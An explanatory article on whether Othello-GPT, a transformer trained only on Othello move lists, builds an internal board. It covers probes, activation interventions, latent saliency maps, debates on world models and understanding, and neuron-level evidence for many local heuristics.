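# Whether transformers trained on board games learn the board, and what attention maps can show of it

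## Othello, sequence models and what a learned board would mean

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6". It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it learned to continue a game with a legal move almost every time without being given the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that a board exists. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on where the discs are and what colour each one shows. The network might therefore keep some internal record of the board, rely on many local rules about which moves can follow which, or do something in between. Researchers have argued about this since 2022. Othello-GPT is small enough to examine in detail, while the same question is much harder to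 test in large language models, which might model the world that their text describes or only the text.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, share an eight-by-eight board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Black moves first.

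Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc that outflanks at least one opposing disc. The outflanked discs must form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The player must flip all the outflanked discs, in every direction, even if it would be better not to. A disc that ends up between two enemy discs only because a neighbour flipped keeps its colour. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn, but a player who has a move must make it. When neither side can move, the player with more discs showing wins.

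A short opening from *Rules and notation*, the first chapter of an introductory book on Othello, shows how restless the colours are.

| Move | Disc placed | Discs that flip | e5 afterwards | f5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | white | empty |
| 1 | Black, f5 | e5 | black | black |
| 2 | White, f6 | e5 | white | black |
| 3 | Black, e6 | e5 | black | black |
| 4 | White, f4 | e4 and f5 | black | white |
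| 5 | Black, e3 | e4 | black | white |
| 6 | White, c5 | d5 and e5 | white | white |

In Othello, the effect of a move depends on the moves before it. In the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5, the disc on e5 changes colour four times, although neither player plays on e5. Black's first disc, on f5, turns white on move 4, because White's new disc on f4 and its earlier one on f6 enclose it. Had White played f4 on move 2, with f6 still empty, the move would have flipped e4 and left f5 black.

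After these six moves Black has six legal replies: b6, c4, c6, g4, g5 and g6. The move to b6 is legal only because c5 and d4 are white and e3, further along the same diagonal, is black.

### From a game to a list of tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. Their vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four central squares need no words because they are filled before the first move. A4 is the 4th word and H6 is the 58th.

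To the network these are bare index numbers. Nothing in the input marks A4 and A5 as neighbours, or says that the words belong to a grid. The list doesn't record which discs flipped, and it doesn't record who moved. As long as the players alternate, odd places in the list belong to Black and even places to White, but the vocabulary has no word for a forfeited turn, so after one of those the pattern shifts without notice. (Li and colleagues give the possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, where the official rules have C4, D3, E6 and F5. Their board is a mirror image of the official one, which makes no difference to the game.)

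Whether a square is occupied is easy to recover from such a list. A square outside the centre holds a disc if and only if its word has occurred, and Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the input, so a weighted sum over the words can compute it. A disc's colour is harder to recover because it depends on how moves combine, which no sum of separate contributions from each move captures in general. For example, the colour of f5 after move 4 depends on f4, f5 and f6 together. A short conventional program can compute the colours by replaying the game, which gives researchers an exact answer key for every position. This answer key is a large part of Othello's appeal as a test case, along with a game tree far too large to memorise and rules simpler than those of chess.

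### Inside the transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Othello-GPT is a later variant with eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer, and a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the sequence. Its input positions are successive moves, whereas some later models take the squares of the current board as input.

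The computation starts with an embedding, a table that assigns each of the 60 words its own vector. The entries are random at first, and training adjusts them. Attention by itself is largely insensitive to order, so the network adds a second vector, the position embedding, that depends only on whether the move came first, second, third and so on. Order matters in Othello because a move's place in the list is the main clue to who made it.

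The sum of the two is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps at each position. Every later component computes something from this vector and adds its result back in. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at move $t$ when the layer begins, then

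$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x)_t, \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}}).$$

The stream at any point is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can split it into those parts to see what each component contributed.

The attention heads do the only work that crosses from one position to another. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update move $t$, the head compares the query of $t$ with the key of each move $s$ up to and including $t$, converts the results into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

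$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, 64 for a network of this size. Without division by its square root, the scores can grow so large that a head puts nearly all its weight on one position early in training, which slows learning. A fourth matrix converts $o_t$ back to 512 numbers, which are added to the stream. As an invented example, suppose that at move 4 of the opening above a head's scaled scores are 2 for f5, 0 for f6, 2 for e6 and 0 for f4. The weights would be about 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, and the output would be mostly an average of the values at f5 and e6.

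The sum stops at $t$ because of the causal mask. During training the network predicts the next move at every position in a game at once, and if position 4 could draw on position 5, it could copy the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the mask as a matrix $M$ added to the scores before the weights are computed. Its entries are minus infinity wherever a position would draw on a later one.

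The attention map for one head and one game is the full set of weights $a_{t,s}$. For the six-move opening, it is a triangular table with 21 entries, whose rows and columns stand for moves in order of play, not for squares. The query-key part of the head determines these weights. The output-value part (the value matrix and the matrix that follows it) determines what the head copies from the positions it weights heavily, which the map doesn't show.

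After attention, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues use $\max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, which maps the vector to a larger size, sets negative entries to zero, and maps it back to its original size. Setting negative entries to zero makes the layer nonlinear, so it can respond to combinations that a weighted sum would miss, such as one square being occupied while another is empty.

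After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into 60 scores, and the softmax function (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in the attention formula) turns the scores into probabilities for the next move. Training adjusts all the matrices to make the move actually played more probable. If the training games consist of moves picked evenly at random from the legal ones, the best possible forecast gives every legal move the same probability. After the six moves above, it would give one sixth to each of Black's six legal replies and zero to the other squares.

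A person with a transcript would work out the board by replaying the game, updating the position up to 60 times in a row. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer has no such loop, so it would need 60 layers to replay a full game at one move per layer, and Othello-GPT has eight. If the network does compute the board, it must process many moves in parallel.

### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those activations, without changing the network. For Othello, they run the network on many games, store the residual stream after each move, and use a conventional program to compute the true state of each square. They then train the probe to predict those states from the stored activations and measure its accuracy on games outside its training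 set.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, $p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ turns 512 numbers into three scores for a square, for example empty, black and white. Li and colleagues also used nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. Predicting "empty" every time would be right about 53% of the time, so the accuracy of both kinds of probe should be compared with that baseline.

Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation between activations and board. To test whether the network's output depends on what the probe reads, researchers intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and comparing the new output with what they predicted. Suppose that, in the position after the six-move opening, they edit the activations until the probe reads e3 as white instead of black. On that altered board, b6 and g5 are no longer legal, e2 becomes legal, and the other four replies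 stay legal. If the network's probabilities shift to match, even though the input moves are unchanged, then the encoding that the probe found plays a causal part in the prediction.

Li and colleagues made the edit by changing the activations in small steps, each time following the gradient that brought the probe's output closer to the target board. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector, taken from a linear probe, to the residual stream. Both methods usually require repeating the edit over several layers, because later layers take in information from earlier moves that still reflects the original board and can undo part of the change.

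### Four claims about a learned board

"The network learned the board" can mean several things, some stronger than others, and people in this debate sometimes use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

The least demanding sense of a learned board is that the board can be decoded from the model's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) start from this idea in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require a function from the activations to a simplified state of the world, chosen from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear ones. Without this restriction, a probe with enough capacity might work out the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also stress this danger in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

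Showing that the network computed the board takes more than a successful probe, because some of what the probe finds may already have been in the input. For example, no line runs past a corner square, so nobody can flip a disc there, and it keeps the colour of the player who placed it. Unless someone has forfeited a turn, that colour depends only on whether the corner move comes at an odd or an even place in the list of moves. A probe that gets corners right therefore shows very little about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could extract it directly from the input. They call it "emergent" only if no such function could extract it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would more or less force the network to contain it.

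A network might compute a perfect board in one part of its residual stream while the later layers base their predictions on another part. Interventions can test whether the network uses the board representation, and to what degree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a representation causally complete if it determines the whole output, and causal if it controls some aspect of the output. As an example of the weaker case, they describe a network trained on product reviews in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing that neuron at one value made the generated text positive and fixing it at another made it negative, though the neuron alone could not determine the next letter.

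The most demanding claim is that the network has a consistent model of the rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines an Othello-like game by a starting board, a rule that says which moves are legal on a given board, and a rule that says how a move changes the board. A network with a consistent model would apply the same two rules at every stage of the game and in every part of the board, whatever order of moves had led to the position. A network without one could still use its encoding of the board for some predictions and rely on shortcuts for others, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that many networks do. Good play doesn't prove that a network has a consistent model either. They point out that a look-up table could predict every board in noughts and crosses without error, and nobody would want to call the table a model of the game.

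The phrase "world model" has no single agreed meaning, as Mitchell (2025) observes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. In the weaker sense, it means an encoding of the current state. Chawla and colleagues use it this way, for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also use the weaker sense, and leave the effects of actions to future work. The stronger sense comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. In that field, a world model captures how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on an agent's actions, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

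Mitchell uses a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas to show the range between these. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be later, and a full simulator can calculate what would happen if the sun were heavier. On this scale, an encoding of the Othello board after the latest move is a map. A model in the stronger sense would have to produce the next board from any board and any legal move.

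In Othello-GPT, it is hard to tell whether the network only represents the board or has also learned how to update it, because a network that has the right board after every move must have accounted for the effects of those moves somehow. But it need not contain a separate update rule. It might work out each square's colour from the whole list of moves every time, rather than by updating the previous board. Most of the Othello research uses "world model" in the modest sense of a representation of the current board, so a paper can show that the network has one and still leave open whether it has learned how a move changes the board.

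## The case that the network builds a board and uses it

Researchers had reason to think that a transformer could follow a board game before anyone trained one on Othello. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained language models on lists of chess moves. Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches, so a researcher can enter only the first half of a move and see which destination the model predicts. The models predicted legal moves so reliably that they appeared to be tracking the position, but the team did not look for the position in the activations.

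Li and colleagues then studied a simpler game, Othello, to decide between two explanations of how a network predicts well. The network might have memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect how the moves come about. Or it might have built a model of the process that produces the moves, which in Othello means the board. They argue for the second explanation.

Kenneth Li's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, retells the argument as a parable. A crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello, calling out each move. It can hear them but can't see the board. After many games the crow starts calling moves too, and almost all of them are legal. One of the players then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The other player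 rearranges some seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The experiments on Othello-GPT follow the same order. They test whether the network makes legal moves, look for a representation of the board inside it, and then change that representation to see whether the moves change to match.

### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT as little help as they could. It starts with random weights, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learns to win at board games, starts with the layout of the board and the rules. Othello-GPT's training also doesn't reward good moves or wins.

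The network was trained on two collections of Othello games. The championship collection has 140,526 games between expert players from two Othello websites, a fifth of them reserved for testing. The synthetic collection has 20 million games for training and another 3.8 million for testing, all made of random legal moves. Random games contain no strategy, so a network trained on them has little to learn except which moves are legal.

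At each step of each test game, Li and colleagues checked whether the move the network rated most probable was legal. The synthetic model chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship model 5.17%, and an untrained copy 93.29%. The championship model probably did worse than the synthetic one because it had only about 112,000 games to learn from and had to predict what an expert would play, which is harder than predicting what the rules allow.

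A network could get a low error rate by memorising transcripts. None of the test games appeared in full in the training set, but many of them must have shared their first few moves with games that did. So Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this result to argue that Othello-GPT can't be a look-up table, because such a table would have no entries for the missing games.

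That argument works against a table of whole transcripts, but not against a large set of smaller regularities. The word C5 still appears later in most of the remaining games, so the network could learn what a disc on C5 does to its neighbours without training on any game that opens there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other orders of moves can also produce some of the boards in the missing quarter. They reply that the network is given only moves, so a familiar board does not mean a familiar input. They had to look inside the network to find out whether it works with a board at all.

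### Reading the board

For each layer they trained a set of 64 probes, one per square, each of which sorts its square into black, white or empty. They tried linear probes first, then probes with one hidden layer:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,x)).$$

ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, makes this probe nonlinear. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong on positions it wasn't trained on.

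| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Two-layer, untrained | Two-layer, championship | Two-layer, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
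| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

An error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square per board. The best linear probe on the same network gets about thirteen wrong, and the two-layer probe on an untrained network about seventeen. Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the results varied by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

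The columns for the untrained network are a control. Even random weights preserve some trace of which moves have occurred, so probes on that network do much better than the 47% error of always guessing "empty". But adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helps there, while it greatly reduces the error on the trained network. If the two-layer probe were computing the board itself from traces of the moves, it should have done well on both networks. Training must have changed the activations in a way that makes the board easier to recover.

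Linear probes recover the board when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Li and colleagues used black and white, and their linear probes did so badly that they concluded the representation was nonlinear. The later success with linear probes strengthens the case that the network builds a board, since a simpler probe has less capacity to compute one that the network doesn't represent.

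The championship model is a weaker example. Its best probes misclassify about six squares per board, and it makes far more illegal predictions. This fits the idea that a network needs an accurate internal board to choose legal moves, but the two models differ in both data and task, so comparing them can't establish the link.

### Changing the board

Li and colleagues changed the network's activations without changing the list of moves, to test whether its predictions depend on the board that the probes read.

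Suppose that a researcher wants the network to continue a game as though one white disc were black. The researcher runs the network on the moves so far and pauses after a chosen layer. The residual stream at the latest move is a vector $x$, from which that layer's probes read a board $B$. The researcher then writes down a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ on one square, and computes the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, a number that grows as the probes' output departs from the target. Training a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce such a loss. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change instead:

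$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

The derivative points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the vector the opposite way, and $\alpha$ scales the size of the step. After enough steps, the probes' output matches the target board. The researcher then puts the edited vector back into the network and runs the next layer.

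The network can restore the old board from earlier moves, though. In one example, an edit flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but its original colour was back by layer 6. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last. In the C4 example, the disc stayed flipped after the later edits.

Starting the edit at layer 4, and so editing five layers, gave the best results. An edit that starts too early changes layers where the network has not yet formed a reliable board. If it starts too late, it still changes what the probes read, but too few layers remain for the network to work out new moves. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to squares other than the target, but this did not clearly help. In runs that started at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

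They tested the method on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

| Boards after the edit | Average errors with the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 0.06 | 2.59 |

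The last column compares the network's original predictions with the altered board. Because the network always gets exactly $N$ choices, each illegal move it includes takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the reachable cases had none. For the unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97%. The scoring is generous because it supplies the number of legal moves, so it tests how well the network ranks the squares but not whether it can determine how many moves are legal.

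The unreachable boards are the stricter test because no list of moves leads to them, so the network can't rely on what it has memorised about such lists. With a reachable board, editing the activations might only make them resemble those that another list of moves would have produced. The network could then predict moves from what it had memorised about similar lists, without using a board. One example of an unreachable board in The Gradient has two separate blocks of discs, which can't occur in a real game because every new disc has to touch an opposing one and no disc ever leaves the board. The network still ranked the legal moves correctly on unreachable boards.

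This is the study's strongest result. Memorised continuations can't explain it, and neither can a probe that merely finds a by-product of the computation, since changing a by-product would not change the moves. Each edit alters only one square, though, and leaves the rest of the position as the game produced it. The tests therefore show that the later layers respond to the encoding of that square as the rules require, but not that the network could work from an entire board that somebody had written into it.

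The Gradient account combines the two experiments into one argument. The probes translate activations into a board, and the interventions translate a chosen board back into activations. Because the translation works in both directions, the network and an ordinary Othello program share an intermediate stage as well as an output. A supporter of the board view can reasonably argue that this is enough to call that stage a representation of the board.

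### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used the intervention to draw pictures of what a prediction depends on. They call them latent saliency maps: "latent" because the method alters the network's internal activations and not its input. Each map explains one predicted move, $p$. The procedure records the probability $p_0$ that the network gives to that move in an ordinary run. It then flips the discs on the board one at a time by intervention, records the new probability $p_s$ for each square $s$, and gives the square the score

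$$S_s = p_0 - p_s.$$

A high score means that the move becomes less likely when the disc on that square changes colour. The researchers subtract the average score, then colour each square of a drawn board from blue (low) to red (high). In the worked example in The Gradient, they flip a white disc on D4 to black during the run and check how the probability of D6 changes. D5 has the highest score on that map.

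In the synthetic model's maps, the discs that make the move legal nearly always score higher than other squares. These are the opposing discs next to the new one and the disc of the mover's own colour at the far end of the line. A person who knew Othello could guess from these maps that the model's task was to name legal moves. In the championship model's maps, the discs that matter for legality also score highly, but so do many other squares. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since an expert's choice of move depends on the whole position.

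The maps can miss discs that a move flips, as in the position after f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. Black can play b6 because c5 and d4 are white and e3 is black. A perfect predictor of random games would give b6 a probability of one sixth. Flipping c5 or e3 makes the move illegal, so each of those squares scores 0.17. Flipping d4 leaves it legal, because the black disc on d4 then closes the line. d4 still scores 0.04, but only because the flip also makes d6 and g7 legal, which lowers each move's share from a sixth to an eighth. A map of this position would therefore make d4 look almost irrelevant, although b6 flips it. Li and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own maps, where only the first of several flipped discs shows up. They also point out that when a move captures along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so the map can miss both.

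A latent saliency map has one cell for each square of the board, whereas an attention map's rows and columns stand for moves. The researchers supply the grid when they draw the map, so the evidence is in the scores, which show that the prediction depends on the squares named in the rules.

### From a board to understanding

The modest conclusion is that Othello-GPT encodes the board and that the encoding plays a part in its predictions. Li does not go much further. He says the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control, but he declines to comment on whether it "understands" what it hears.

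Others have used the Othello studies to argue that large language models develop world models. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) calls the studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence for this claim. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 letter, *Does AI Understand the World?* He finds Othello-GPT a convincing example of a network that discovered the board and the rules behind the moves, and has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. As further evidence, he notes that a model tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. He concludes that such models understand the world to some extent, but acknowledges that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, which in his view makes the question one for philosophy.

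The first step already goes a little beyond the evidence, which is about the current position, not the rules that turn one position into the next.

The move from Othello to human text is larger. The Gradient article itself warns that in Othello the board contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the next move, and researchers know exactly what it looks like. For a large language model, they know only a small part of the world that its text describes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) separates two questions that Ng treats as one. The first is whether a model of text understands human language, and the second is whether its grasp of language gives it an understanding of the world. An experiment on Othello answers neither question, and each needs its own evidence.

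Whether a world model amounts to understanding depends mostly on how understanding is defined. Freeborn proposes a deliberately undemanding definition. A system understands some property of a target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, if stable rules connect the model to the target, and if the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of all the cases and predicts better than chance, which rules out pure memorisation. Othello-GPT meets the definition because its activations encode the board, the encoding follows the game, fixed conventions link words to squares and activations to discs, and the interventions show that the predictions depend on the encoding. Freeborn concludes that the network has a systematic understanding of the game and of the state of the board, but the evidence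 that it understands the state of the board is much stronger.

Freeborn also thinks that such understanding usually falls short of the scientific ideal. He calls it "fractured" because networks tend to use variables that people would not choose and to rely on many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. He considers Othello-GPT a mild case, since it does represent the board, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

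In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish knowledge of fixed facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, from the ability to update an internal model as the world changes. They use Othello-GPT as their example of the second. Othello suits this purpose because its discs change colour often.

To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the network updates its board, not only that the board is right after each move. In the original study's closest thing to direct evidence, Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long each had been in its current state. For probes of moderate size, accuracy was low just after a change, rose for a while and then fell again. They infer that the network is uncertain around each change and later loses some of what it had represented. This is less orderly than the updating done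 by the crow in the parable, which nudges a seed into place after every move.

How we interpret Ng's claim also depends on what we expect a system that understands to be able to do. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) illustrates this with two systems that hold the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map, so no test on it could tell them apart. Then both receive a full set of reports about a different environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps the old one because it has no way of recording the reports.

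Wu's distinction doesn't undermine the main finding about Othello-GPT. The interventions show that the network has a board representation and uses it, and if that is all Ng means by understanding, Wu accepts the description. They don't show whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The training process did produce a board representation from moves alone, but training has ended by the time anyone tests the network. Wu does not accuse Ng of claiming otherwise, but readers may take the word "understanding" to imply an ability to learn that nobody has tested.

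Some philosophers doubt that better evidence of world models would show that a network understands. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether tracking states and predicting consequences is enough for human-level understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the whole approach. On this view, meaning comes from taking part in a human practice, and a world model is "a representation without a practice", so making it richer brings it no closer to meaning. The paper also argues that any model leaves things out, and that only people can say which omissions are mistakes.

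That last point is less convincing for Othello than it might be for language, because the rules determine which details of the board matter and training penalises the network when it gets them wrong. But people chose the game and the training objective, and a defender of the practice view will say that the standard of correctness came from those choices. No probe or intervention could settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept every measurement in the study.

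In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) put the question in a form that experiments can address. They treat a claim that a network understands a subject as a claim about its internal organisation. On their account, the network must contain mechanisms that reflect the subject's structure, it must use them reliably, and they must control its output. Queloz and Beckmann also warn against expecting a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and the two together give 95. They therefore object to Freeborn's word "fractured", because having many parallel mechanisms can make a network more robust and need not be a defect.

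By their standard, Li and colleagues found one mechanism of the right kind and showed that it can control the output. They did not show how often the network relies on it in ordinary play, or what other mechanisms contribute to the same predictions. A network could respond correctly to every edit of its internal board and still make many of its ordinary predictions using simpler rules about which moves have occurred.

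## The case that the network applies many local rules

Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but not how it gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. In mid-2024 a group of student researchers examined the individual neurons involved in these two steps. They argued that the network carries out both with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, but their combined contributions give the right answer nearly every time. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* says this account complicates the world-model story.

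If that is correct, the network has separate rules for particular squares and lines, and no general rule that outflanked discs flip. The researchers could not rule out a short algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the network uses only the rules.

### A rule about one column

The rules are mostly in the MLP layers, each of which has 2,048 hidden neurons. A neuron's input weights determine what activates it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Linear probes give a direction in the stream for each state of each square, so comparing a neuron's weights with those directions shows which squares it responds to and which squares' representations it changes. The group numbered the layers from 0 to 7, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer.

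That neuron implements the group's main example. If the latest move is A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, the neuron shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the same label as "yours"). Letters label rows in the group's notation, so the four squares form a column running in from the top edge. D4 is a centre square and always holds a disc, which is presumably why the rule has no condition for it. Just after A4 is played, "theirs" refers to the player who made that move. If the move captures discs down the column, the flipped discs become that player's, so the rule is right.

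The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces the rule back from the sixth move of one game. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal odds of being "mine" or "theirs", and after layer 1 it correctly gives "theirs". The neuron L1N421 supplies about 37% of that change, and about 60% of its activation comes from the appearance of A4 in the move list. Multiplying the two shows that the rule explains 20 to 25% of the change at C4. Two more neurons in the same layer change the probe's readings of several squares below A4 and account for much of the rest, so even this small update combines several overlapping rules.

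The condition on B4 depends on another neuron, L0N377, which switches L1N421 off. L0N377 is active when A4 is played before B4 has been. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads in layer 0 carry a strong negative signal forward from that move and keep L0N377 inactive.

The network can track which squares are occupied more easily than it can track the colours of the discs. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note, finds a simpler mechanism for this easier task. Layer 0 appears to have one "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, active only when that square is the latest move. Attention heads carry information about earlier moves forward. This seems redundant, because the embedding already records which square has just been filled. The only explanation the note offers is that the network may have spare capacity.

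A disc on A4 can also capture along the top row or a diagonal without flipping any discs in the column below it. In 13 of the 50 games the group examined, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs" after a player moved to A4. One of the two squares was blank in six of these games, and L1N421 stayed inactive only in those six. In the other seven, both squares held discs, at least one of which was "mine", and the neuron pushed the encoding in the wrong direction. The table shows how the probe's reading of the affected squares changed afterwards, counting a reading as settled once its probability passed 0.8.

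| Game | Square that was really "mine" | Reading after successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C4 | theirs in layer 1, unsettled in 2, mine in 3 |
| 12 | C4 | theirs in layer 2, unsettled in 3, mine in 4 |
| 23 | B4 and C4 | theirs in layer 2, unsettled in 3, mine in 4 |
| 26 | B4 | theirs in layer 0, unsettled in 1 and 2, mine in 3 |
| 26 | C4 | unsettled in layers 0 to 2, mine in 3 |
| 32 | C4 | unsettled in layers 0 to 2, mine in 3 |
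| 39 | C4 | theirs in layer 0, unsettled in 1 and 2, mine in 3 |
| 47 | C4 | unsettled in layer 0, mine in 1 |

Later layers corrected the mistake every time. L1N421 can't be the only cause, because in games 26 and 39 the reading was already wrong before layer 1. In game 47, other components in layer 1 outweighed it.

The rule is a guess based on which squares hold discs, regardless of their colours. The group also found that it does not carry over to shifted positions on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would.

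Across many games, the probe's readings of the board rise and fall between layers 0 and 4 before they settle, as they would if the network added up many fallible rules. But the group trained the probe on layer 6 and then applied it to earlier layers, so some of the fluctuation may come from changes in how the network encodes the board rather than in the board state it computes.

### Neurons that recognise legal moves

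The group found much neater rules in the second half of the network. They defined a "pattern" as a line of discs that makes a move legal, such as the white discs on c5 and d4 and the black disc on e3 that let Black play b6. They counted 1,036 patterns, 15 to 18 for each square.

They then treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off, and looked for neurons that are on when any of a set of patterns is present, where all the patterns in the set make the same move legal. Their measure was the F1 score,

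$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's activations that coincide with one of its patterns, and recall $R$ is the share of the patterns' occurrences that activate it. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4, 5 and 6 between them covered 75.2% of all patterns. When the group admitted every neuron with a score above 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%.

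The true coverage is probably higher. Counting every line of every length gives 1,036 patterns only if one includes the four centre squares. Those squares are never empty, so their 76 patterns can never occur. Out of the remaining 960, the two figures become about 81% and 98%.

The group tested whether the network depends on these neurons by switching them off, one at a time, in positions containing their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and raised that of the other squares by 0.03%, so the effect is specific to the matching move but small. There are 610 neurons for 60 moves, so several must serve the same move, and the others may make up for the loss of one.

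In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The group's explanation is that training on random games rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves, so the last layer reduces the scores of moves that earlier layers promoted too strongly.

Some neurons, which the group called clock neurons, depend on the move number and hardly at all on the moves themselves. They could be useful because a corner can't be legal in the first few moves and edge squares become more likely towards the end. A network that used only the rules of Othello wouldn't need these probabilities, but the group did not establish what the later layers do with the clock neurons' output.

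### Describing neurons with decision trees

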